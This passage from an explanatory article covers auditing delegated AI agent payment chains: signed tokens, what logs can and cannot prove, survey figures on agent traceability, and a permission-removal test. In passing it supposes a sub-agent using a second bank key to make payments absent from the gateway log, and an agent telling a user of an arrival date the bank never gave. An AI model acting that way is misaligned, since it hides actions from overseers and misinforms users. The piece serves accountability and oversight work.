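In the stronger versions of the design by Prasad and colleagues, the acting agents also sign each step. The authorisation server keeps those signatures, and the token contains only a signed summary that links the steps. This keeps tokens small, but an auditor can check the agents' signatures later only if the server still has them.

### What a record cannot prove

A well-kept record can prove which credential the sub-agent used, what it asked the bank to do and which rule released the payment. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof of intent. A signature shows that someone with a certain key approved certain data, but not that Dana understood and wanted this particular transfer, because a language model made decisions between her request and the call to the bank. They argue that a person has to approve the specific action, or the system needs a formal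 proof that the action falls within her original instruction, because more cryptography won't solve the problem.

The log also doesn't establish why the model chose a step. At step 4, it can show that a rule allowed purchases of up to 50 euros and that the report cost 30. If the model also wrote "checking the supplier's finances before payment", the employer could save that sentence, but it would be weak evidence of what caused the purchase, like the PocketOS agent's "confession". The auditor doesn't need the explanation to determine whether the agent was allowed to buy the report, but it could help an engineer who wants to prevent unnecessary purchases.

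A log also can't prove that nothing else happened. If the sub-agent has a second bank key that works without the gateway, it could make a payment that doesn't appear in the gateway's log, even though the log is intact.

### How well companies can trace their agents

Most of the available figures come from Cloud Security Alliance surveys paid for by companies that sell security products. In February, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84% of organisations in a survey commissioned by Strata Identity doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. Strata also reports that 35% relied on shared service accounts for agents, the arrangement that produced the short log, and that only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

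*Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* describes the 28% differently, as organisations that can trace agents to "an initiating system or human" in all their environments. Some of these may be able to trace an agent only to a system, so the share that can always identify a person may be below 28%. But the other 72% may include organisations that can trace agents in most environments, so Surapani and colleagues go too far when they infer that, if the survey is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability.

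The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents to a March survey commissioned by Aembit said they couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 24% of respondents said that an action exceeding an agent's scope must be logged, 38% said it needs human approval, and only 11% said their systems block it automatically.

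These surveys record what staff believe about their own systems, and the sponsors benefit when the answers are worrying. Surapani and colleagues treat such numbers as indicative, but their reading of product documentation supports the survey findings. They rate the audit logging of Amazon Bedrock Agents "substantial" within one organisation, although the role that makes each call doesn't identify the person behind it. In their example of a workflow that spans two companies, they found nothing that connects the companies' logs.

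### A test for a working chain

A reviewer can test one chain directly instead of relying on a survey or a vendor's description. The test should run on a copy of the system with a test bank account, because it involves deliberately breaking a permission.

1. Run Dana's request and pick one effect in the system that received it, such as the payment on the test bank's statement. Starting from the agent's own log would miss any action that the log lacks.
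2. Trace the payment back to the request using only the recorded identifiers. If the reviewer has to match entries by time or amount, the trail has a gap at that point.
3. Write down which steps depend on one permission, such as Dana's right to request payments.
4. Remove that permission and run the request again.
5. Compare the steps that the system refuses with the written prediction.

Without Dana's payment right, steps 1 to 4 can still run, but the later ones should change:

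| Step | Expected result | Likely fault if it still happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5b. Transfer | The gateway refuses it and logs the missing permission | The sub-agent is using authority that doesn't depend on Dana |
| 6. Ledger entry | None | The accounting software doesn't wait for the bank's confirmation |
| 7. Email with an arrival date | None, and the agent tells Dana that the payment failed | The model can announce a date that the bank never gave |

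The reviewer should then repeat the run and remove the permission after step 3, when the agents may already have their tokens. This tests whether removing the permission takes effect in a chain already in progress. A final run with the permission restored should pay Harlow normally. If it doesn't, something other than the missing permission may have caused the refusals.
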